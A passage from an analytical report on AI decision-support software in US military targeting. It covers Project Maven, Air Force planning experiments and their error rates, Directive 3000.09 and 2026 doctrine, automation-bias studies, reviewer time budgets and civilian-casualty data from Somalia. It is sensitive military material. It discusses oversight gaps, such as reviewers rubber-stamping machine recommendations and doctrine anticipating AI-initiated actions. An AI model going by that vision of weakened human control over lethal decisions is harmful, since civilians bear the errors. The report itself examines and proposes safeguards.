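| 1,000 a day, later 5,000 | Targets the system could process | Manson |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours in Iran | Targets struck | CSIS |
| More than 2,000 in the first 96 hours | Targets identified and bombed | Terrill |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Harper |

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) repeats Manson's figures of 1,000 and 5,000 and credits the increase to language models. That attribution fits what an anonymous NGA official told Manson, that language models made targeting five times faster on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But "process" could mean that the software detected an object, that a person confirmed the label or that someone nominated a target.

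Strikes in Iran averaged about 340 a day, or 7% of 5,000. Explaining the gap would require the number of recommendations and approvals for the same days, and the table includes neither. A defender could argue that commanders rejected most of the software's recommendations. It could equally be that the forces lacked aircraft, that many objects were listed twice, or that 5,000 was a capacity the system never reached in Iran.

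The first day in Iran is also a poor measure of daily output. If American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 2,000 in the first 96, they hit roughly 330 a day over the next three days, close to the average for the whole campaign. The most likely reason for the drop is that staff had prepared many of the first day's attacks in advance. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the 1,000 strikes didn't have to be the result of AI, though she also cited the American command's claim that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but an attacker's first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready.

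Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning attacks on about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make each planner between 1,300 and 2,600 times as productive, compared with the fiftyfold gain implied by the NGA official's two figures. Sankar's company sells the software, and Democracy Now!'s excerpt from the interview doesn't specify which tasks he counted. His two-week figure supports the idea that planning began before the first strike.

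In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets. An assessment quoted by CSIS puts the corps' cell at about 20 people and the earlier one at more than 2,000. That 99% cut in staff is impressive even if the 2003 count included people whose jobs the corps left to other units. But the 2003 cell worked in a war, while the organisers of an exercise usually know which objects are supposed to be targets. A small team in an exercise can therefore match a wartime cell's speed without facing the same uncertainty about who is in a truck. The assessment doesn't give an error rate for either cell.

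### Machine plans against human plans

In a series of experiments in Las Vegas, the US Air Force has compared plans made by software with plans made by people. It called the 2025 experiments DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) and a larger one in May 2026 MASH. Companies had about two weeks to write software, and military staff then used it in simulated battles.

| Experiment | Speed | Unusable machine plans | Unusable human plans |
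|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Decisions seven times faster with software | Not given | Not given |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | About 30% for one company | "Commensurate" with the software's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 3% for the best tool | 52% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Not given | Not given |

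Breaking Defense reported that staff who used the tools in DASH-1 dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said that the faster decisions contained no more mistakes than those made without software.

DASH-2 tested software on the same job as the example with three aircraft, matching weapons to a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that when a task appeared on the screen, the software ranked the available weapons, often with reasons. Real choices are more complicated than the example because one attack may need weapons from two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The task was to find the best weapon for a target that somebody had already identified, so a program could have scored perfectly even if that identification was wrong.

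The speed-up depends on how it is measured. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI produced 400 times as many plans per minute as people did. The AI took 8 seconds to produce a batch of plans and people took 16 minutes, a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said that recommendations came 16 times faster. The smallest figure may be closest to what a commander would notice, because a team doesn't need 300 ways to attack one target.

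Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. If that company was one of the two, its program produced around 1,800 invalid solutions, or 90 per problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* still describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance.

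The errors were hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Each part of such a plan looks sensible, so to catch the error a reviewer has to know how the sensor behaves in cloud and remember to check the forecast.

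A ranked list helps only partly, because one fault can put several bad plans at the top. A program that ignores cloud, for example, could rank three infrared weapons first. Ohlund said that one change to the DASH-2 algorithm would have raised validity from about 70% to over 90%, which means that a single fault caused about two thirds of the bad plans. If the errors had been independent, with 30% of plans bad, the chance that all three of the top plans were bad would have been under 3% (0.3³), and a careful reviewer would nearly always have found a good one. Engineers can remove a shared fault once someone finds it, which takes less time than retraining hundreds of officers.

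Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. This time the plans had to combine air, sea, space and cyber forces, and Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve within an hour. Most participants knew air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages long, but the people often forgot them under pressure. The company behind the best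 tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its program could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action was also just one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The comparison also sets the best machine against a general figure for the people, so the best human team may have done much better than 48%, and the worst tool much worse than 97%. Neither account gives the number of plans, so the 3% could be one bad plan out of 33 or 180 out of 6,000. Weather had caused trouble in DASH-2, but it affected DASH-3 only when organisers manually announced a change such as an airfield closing. The experiment shows that software can beat overloaded people on unfamiliar planning problems when somebody has prepared the data well. It is weaker evidence about how software would compare with an experienced crew planning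 a routine drone strike.

MASH connected three programs from different companies. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the first identified objects, the second matched them with weapons and the third generated courses of action. One captain said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task without the tools and could do five or six in that time with them.

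Each program in such a chain depends on the one before. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9³). A count of bad plans would therefore be especially useful for MASH, but Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* also describes a 2026 experiment in which a Space Force member led the crew using the tools. It reports faster work but does not count unusable plans.

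### The case for speed and the time to check

One military argument for speed is that targets can move before they are hit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American analysts began sending the Ukrainians "points of interest". They chose that term because the United States did not want to become a direct participant in the war by naming targets. In one case Manson describes, they reported a mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. Ukraine's ministry treats the time from detection to attack as the main measure of battlefield effectiveness.

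Faster planning can also keep attacks from being based on outdated assumptions. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that decision-support software could shorten the three-day preparation of the daily air plan while maintaining quality and human judgement. A plan made this morning can account for a family that moved into the target building last night, if somebody checks. Software may also suggest better options. A sergeant in DASH-2 said he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might have done so without endangering a crew. Participants told Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force psychologist, that they wanted the tools immediately, though she acknowledged in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect".

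Critics worry that people can't check targets as fast as software supplies them. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but was eventually clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. RUSI warns that because of the difference in speed between people and machines, the technology may end up determining the decisions. CSIS disagrees, and writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement.

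Whether targeting software reduces the time spent checking a target depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a strike on a truck takes an hour to prepare, with 40 minutes for gathering data and matching weapons and 20 for checking who is in the truck. Software that cuts the 40 minutes to one makes the whole process almost three times faster and still leaves 20 minutes for checking. If a commander then wants the process to be ten times faster than it was originally, it can take only 6 minutes, which leaves 5 for checking.

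An army can avoid this choice by having more people check targets in parallel. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 targets a day would occupy about 139 people on 12-hour shifts, seven times the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell. If staff fully checked only the targets they were about to strike, they would need about ten people for the Iran campaign's average of 340 a day, and about 28 for a day with 1,000 strikes. These numbers are rough, and some checks take days. Still, proper review seems feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign, provided that commanders don't treat every hour of it as a delay to eliminate.

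## The person who approves the recommendation

Extra reviewers help only if they know what to check and have the means to check it. The law of armed conflict sets the questions they must answer but doesn't specify how long they must spend on them.

### What the approver must establish

An officer who approves the software's recommendation to attack the pickup parked at the farm needs good grounds to believe that the pickup or its driver is a military target. The pickup qualifies if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage, and the driver qualifies if he is a fighter or is taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Rules of engagement also require positive identification, which the ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI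 systems in military targeting support* (2024) explains as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate.

The officer must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that limit harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. An officer can wait an hour to see who gets into a parked truck that poses no threat, but may not be able to wait while a mortar is firing at a base.

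Even against a military target, the civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are within reach of the blast, but no formula can determine how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a bomb truck. The comparison also depends on identifying the target correctly. If the tracker swapped the two pickups under the bridge, destroying the farmer's truck brings no military advantage that could justify harming anyone.

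The law judges officers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which is how the inspector general could find no violation in the Kabul strike although all ten of the dead were civilians. An officer who reasonably relied on a wrong recommendation may likewise have broken no law. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends partly on what the officer knew about the software. An officer who knows that only 15% of flagged vehicles carry weapons, as in the earlier example, can't treat a flag as reasonable certainty. If officers have never seen an error rate, they have no good way to judge how reliable a flag is.

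### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The best-known American rule on human control is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

Its procedures require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Before the second approval, the officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that testing took place in realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need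 the senior reviews, but they must still meet the rules on testing, interfaces and training.

The directive covers only weapon systems, and it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. So in a Reaper strike on the pickup, both the software that recommended the target and the missile that destroyed it could fall outside the directive. The directive does cover any autonomous or semi-autonomous functions of the Reaper itself, because it is an armed aircraft.

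The rules that apply can therefore depend on where the software is installed. A detector built into an armed drone's targeting equipment would come under the directive as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same detector on a server in an operations centre can count as an ordinary information system, even though the officer sees the same box around a truck in both cases.

Decision-support software is still subject to the law of war and to the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in February 2020. Under those principles, personnel remain responsible for how they use AI, and the AI's methods and data sources must be open to audit. But they don't require anything like the senior reviews for autonomous weapons.

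### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and after that the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum refers to AI systems in general that respect the chain of command, so a new version of the directive could cover more than weapons.

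A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a quick rewrite could endanger troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Shanahan, Maven's former head, called the deadline tight.

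Congress was working on its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also mentions an earlier Pentagon order implying that existing restraints on AI were open to reassessment. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons. The bill mentions human judgement but doesn't specify what that would involve.

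A less public change may matter more to people who use Maven. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the services choose what to attack, including their use of software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter foresees a shift from people starting actions with help from machines to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The same doctrine tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational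 decisions. That describes current practice, so it neither conflicts with the chapter nor rules out the future described there.

The main United Nations talks are about weapons, but the May 2025 draft text from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons includes a relevant measure, which asks states to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. According to The Cove, a professional-education site run by the Australian Army, 42 states told the group in September 2025 that they supported "meaningful human control". Britain's military AI rules use "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases sets a minimum time or standard of evidence for approving a target. A separate, non-binding political declaration from 2023, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers military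 AI generally and calls for training against automation bias.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system by how each affects the decision to use force and how much of the targeting process it covers. Decision-support software can cover more of the process, because it can affect every step from the first detection to the choice of weapon.

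### Decisions the approver never sees

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They say people often regard such software as harmless because it is supposed to assist human decisions without influencing them. Their case study is the reported Israeli use of Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". They add that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can all weaken oversight.

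In the invented example of 10,000 vehicles, the software forwards 585 and drops the rest. The approver sees a pickup already proposed as a target, with a rank and a choice of three aircraft. The signature and the threshold already contain many of the legally important judgements, such as which behaviour counts as hostile and how much doubt is acceptable. An officer who approves recommendations one at a time has no occasion to revisit those judgements.

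Dorsey and Bo's argument is strong for Lavender, which proposes people to kill, but weaker for a program that matches an aircraft with a tank that a scout has already identified. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often fails to carry over to another, and they separately discuss programs that process intelligence and programs that nominate targets.

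Kahn and colleagues object that critics too often blame the software for human error, though they make an exception where standing procedures tell operators to accept recommendations without thinking. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Under the 1977 protocol, everyone who plans or decides on an attack has a duty to take precautions, including the commander who set the threshold or wrote the procedure and the officer who clicked "approve". Investigators who examine only the final click will miss the decisions that made the error likely.

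Assaad and Dorsey (2025) acknowledge in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that defenders of the software expect it to make attacks more accurate and improve compliance with the law. This is plausible for some duties. For example, a program can compare every proposed target with the no-strike list without tiring. That leaves the approver to catch what the program can't, which takes time.

### Seconds per decision

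CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, as promising in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chose and those it dismissed. For one person, that would leave:

3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 3.6 seconds each

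If 20 people divided the work, each decision would get 72 seconds. The table shows roughly what one person can do in that time, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute and video played at eight times normal speed.

| Time | Reading | Video | Questions a reviewer could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 14 words | 29 seconds | Does the object look like its label? |
| 72 seconds | 290 words | 10 minutes | How old is the image? Is the place on the no-strike list? Are people visible nearby? |
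| 20 minutes | 4,800 words | 2 hours 40 minutes | Who has come and gone? What is the building used for? Does a second analyst agree? |

An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, which falls between the first two rows. A reviewer could not find out who was in the truck in the time given in either row, unless somebody else had already done the work and summarised it. Watching all eight hours of the Kabul footage at eight times normal speed would take an hour.

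Reviewers would have 72 seconds per target only if all 20 did nothing but review targets, without breaks, and each target needed only one reviewer. If an intelligence officer and a lawyer each had to review every target, each would have 36 seconds.

Many decisions, however, are easy. If 20 people review 1,000 candidate targets in an hour, they have 72,000 seconds of working time between them. If they dismissed 900 candidates in 10 seconds each, they would have 63,000 seconds left for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes per target. A hasty dismissal may let an armed group escape, but it doesn't lead to a strike on a civilian. The team can therefore work at this rate and still review possible strikes carefully if it refuses most candidates. If it approves most of them, 20 people aren't enough. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 approvals an hour would take about 333 reviewers.

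### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

More time helps only if reviewers are prepared to disagree with the software. Kahn and colleagues tested this with a picture task. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to a 2022 international survey of 9,000 adults, choosing those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

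Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

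The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Kahn and colleagues also found that the public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the cadets 44.4%, which is no significant difference.

Their regression gives much higher rates for following wrong advice, 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The people did not behave differently. The first set of percentages divides by all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Because correctness was random, about half the trials had wrong advice:

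public: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18%  
cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 8%

The regression uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it. The higher figures are the relevant ones for judging what happens when the software makes a mistake.

The 45% has a similar problem. It seems to count everyone who received correct advice and didn't switch, including people whose first answer was already right. The number of trials supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of those rounds, there should be about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the results. So the 516 must include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer.

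A rough correction is possible. In practice the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easy rounds were equally accurate, the rates among people who actually disagreed with the AI look like this:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to wrong advice (share of all trials) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Gave in to wrong advice (share of wrong-advice trials) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
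| Gave in to wrong advice that contradicted them (estimate) | about 35% | about 10% |
| Refused correct advice that contradicted them (estimate) | about 80% | about 50% |

The last figure for the cadets comes from only about 60 trials, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. But the estimates suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. The published 45% would not reveal such a difference. The estimates also show plenty of under-trust in both groups.

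Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. That is possible, but in the regression, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict these errors. The cadets also received their invitation from the course director, got a small bonus in course points for completing the survey, and answered it three years after the public did. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more careful than those who ignore the email.

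Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the public. The "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a false claim about quality. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but an officer who trusts a displayed confidence of 90% would be misled in the same way by the Air Force program that was right 25% of the time.

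Cadets switched about as often with AI advice (6.5% of trials) as with human advice (6.1%). The Uruzgan crew also resisted human advice they didn't want to hear. Software's largest effect is on the number of recommendations that arrive.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants imagined controlling an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

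When the robot disagreed, most people reversed their judgement, in about two thirds of cases in the larger experiment, even though the instructions had warned them that the machine could be wrong. Their accuracy fell substantially because the robot's advice was random. In a hypothetical case, someone who is right 70% of the time and switches in two thirds of disagreements with a coin flip will end up right only about 57% of the time.

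Holbrook's participants gave in far more often than the public did in the aircraft task, even by the estimate of 35%. The most likely reason is that they had less evidence to check. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wing with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture and nothing on the screen that could settle the question. An approver who can see that a "tank" is a tractor resembles the aircraft participants, but one who sees a name with a score of 0.86, computed from thousands of phone records, is much closer to Holbrook's.

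Together the experiments show that over-trust and under-trust are separate errors, and that the same group can be prone to both. Making officers more sceptical might save a farmer from a wrong recommendation but also lead a crew to ignore a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

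Neither study comes close to the conditions in an operations centre. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, with ten aircraft and no superior waiting for an answer. Participants didn't work through the night, and refusing a target would not have slowed a campaign. Half the AI advice in the aircraft task was wrong, a far higher share than any army would knowingly tolerate. The aircraft study also did not test half of the definition of automation bias, because participants had no chance to notice something the machine had failed to report.

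### Accepting suggestions in series

Users' accounts fill some of the gaps in the experiments. The artillery targeter in Manson's reporting started out as a sceptic but came to click "accept" again and again, and the Israeli officer B. described himself as a stamp of approval. Each account comes from one person, but both are plausible because looking for rare errors is unrewarding.

If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who checks each one thoroughly will find an error about once in ten checks. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer will find one about once in 50 checks, which take nearly 17 hours at 20 minutes each. After 49 correct recommendations, most people will expect the fiftieth to be correct too. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors from trusting the software too much when it was constantly accurate than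 when its accuracy varied.

Better software can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching mistakes, though fewer mistakes may still get through overall. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of these, 50 get through. If a new version makes only 20 mistakes but its reviewers have become complacent and catch just two, 18 get through. That is safer, but almost all of the safety comes from the software. If the software is then used over unfamiliar terrain and its accuracy drops back to 90%, reviewers who still catch only one mistake in ten would let 90 through.

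An army can't tell how well its reviewers catch the software's mistakes from the share of recommendations they reject. If they reject 2%, the software could be right 98% of the time with reviewers catching every mistake, or right 80% of the time with reviewers catching one mistake in ten.

### Ways to improve the review

The most promising remedy is to give the approver evidence that didn't come from the software. If video analysis and phone data are each wrong about 10% of targets, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same target only 1% of the time. But if an analyst put the phone on a watchlist because of the same video, the phone data adds almost no new evidence. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also look for conflicting evidence, for instance by comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and referring any anomaly to a person. Such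 a check might have identified the aid group's office in Kabul.

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation is a simple alternative, but it may not be enough. Participants in both experiments did this, and many of Holbrook's still deferred to the recommendation. An independent first opinion is useful, but people also need the means to defend it. The research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports this. The designs that worked best encouraged users to verify the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

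Displaying uncertainty helps if the numbers are accurate and measure what the approver needs to know. A score of 0.94 for "truck" doesn't measure whether the driver is hostile, yet it may be the only number on the screen. A more useful display would show the share of similar recommendations that later proved correct and the age of the newest image. Someone would have to keep checking those figures against real outcomes. The cadets' response to an empty label suggests that an unchecked confidence score could be worse than none.

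Planted test cases would directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airport security software already does this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag. A targeting centre could mix recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal stream and block them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers rejected 40 out of 50, their detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which should keep them alert. But planted cases take up reviewers' time, and they have to resemble real mistakes, such as one pickup truck mistaken for another, because a school labelled as a tank would be too easy to reject. The safeguard that blocks strikes on planted targets would also have to work every time.

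Governments mention training more than any other remedy. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show which part of a West Point education helped, if any did. Training also can't make up for missing evidence. An officer who understands automation bias still can't tell from a score whether the person carrying a phone is its owner.

All of these remedies take time, so they depend on some limit to how quickly targets are approved. A ceiling of three approvals an hour for each reviewer would guarantee 20 minutes per target without limiting how many targets the reviewer could dismiss. Some targets would get away, such as a missile launcher that is about to move. An army could reduce the number that escape by varying the limit by type of target, with a short check for a launcher in an open field and a long one for a house or a named person. This would fit the law, since what is feasible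 depends on the circumstances.

It would also expose a weak excuse, because commanders who plan an attack weeks ahead can't convincingly argue that verification wasn't feasible when they scheduled too many strikes for the same morning. But the commander who wants more strikes is usually the one who could raise the ceiling, so any exception should need a written reason that a lawyer outside the operation can read later. If a centre recorded 300 urgent exceptions in a day, the ceiling would no longer be an effective limit.

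## What is known about harm to civilians

A limit on approvals protects civilians by preventing strikes on some targets. Supporters of targeting software argue that better information can also protect civilians, and may let commanders attack sooner. There is too little public evidence to confirm or refute this, mainly because nobody outside the military knows which strikes used which software.

### How software could reduce the harm

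Palantir has built a check that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* explains that the check always consults the no-strike list, a worldwide list of protected sites. The military customer decides how far to search, what other lists to include and how often to repeat the check before an attack.

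The no-strike list can be out of date, so a second Palantir tool searches for newer signs of civilians. These signs could come from phone locations, aid workers' reports, photographs or social media posts, which staff seldom have time to review by hand. In a demonstration in June 2025, the software displayed the civilians it had detected, and the user could confirm or reject each result.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, sees some promise in AI. For example, it could predict more accurately how a weapon would damage essential civilian infrastructure. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to find out who lives near a target.

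David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes the tools but says policy held him back more than a lack of intelligence did. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because commanders could attack some targets only if they were certain of harming no civilians. Software that provides this assurance sooner could shorten the wait. Deptula adds that restraint can also lead to deaths, and asks how many people died because American forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, though nobody can count those deaths. He also thinks the tools would not apply in a war with China, which would involve thousands of targets a day, so his case is limited to smaller campaigns.

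How much the software could help depends on why past strikes harmed civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a study of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025, which killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians. Night attacks caused the largest share of the casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, explained that suspects are easier to find at home at night, when their families are also more likely to be there. The study also linked the casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept.

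Software could help most with the first of these causes, where attackers want to spare bystanders but don't know they are there. Four other phones in a suspect's house suggest that he isn't alone, although phone data would miss a baby. The second cause is a matter of policy. According to reporting that Spink cites, Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a senior Hamas operative from one to 15. Under the higher limit, a correct prediction of ten civilian deaths wouldn't stop an attack. Better detection might not have prevented the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul either, because crews and analysts could see people and vehicles clearly enough but misjudged what they were doing.

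### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, to compare the two years on either side of that date. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

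| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.39 | 79 ÷ 153 ≈ 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but deaths per strike rose by only about a third. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

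Software that finds more targets could raise the death toll even if it makes each strike safer. American forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58%, to 0.16, to keep total deaths at 25 while carrying out 153 strikes.

Some of the change in the rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +17, so the true risk that a strike would harm civilians may not have changed. One or two attacks on crowded houses could also account for the 19 deaths.

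Above all, the comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of the change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. One would expect that change to increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without an algorithm. The Intercept (2025) reported that attacks and reports of civilian casualties also rose sharply in Yemen after Trump relaxed the rules. Maven is not known to have started in Yemen in 2017, which suggests that the rules explain the rise, though the software may have arrived there later.

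It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. The military has kept the number of strikes Maven supported secret, and the special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first because they found it useless. Private contractors took on a larger role in the same period, which is another possible influence. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

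Counts of American air strikes in Somalia, and of the civilians killed in them, vary by source. Other forces also carry out air strikes there, and witnesses may attribute these to the United States. Hiiraan Online concluded that such misattribution probably explains an apparent rise in American strikes from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. Civilian death tolls vary even more, depending on the standard of evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 244 to 407 alleged civilian deaths over the whole campaign. Airwars considers 91 to 167 of these well supported, while the American military has admitted five.

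The data therefore don't show that Maven caused more deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The data also don't support the claim that Maven reduced harm. A defender can argue that the toll would have been higher without it, but would need evidence from the strikes themselves.

### A vehicle in Barisha and a parked car in Iraq

Studying individual cases avoids some of these problems because investigators can examine what the software did. In the three best-documented cases, the evidence that software was involved is stronger than the evidence that it made an error.

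| Strike | Evidence that software took part | Evidence that its output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
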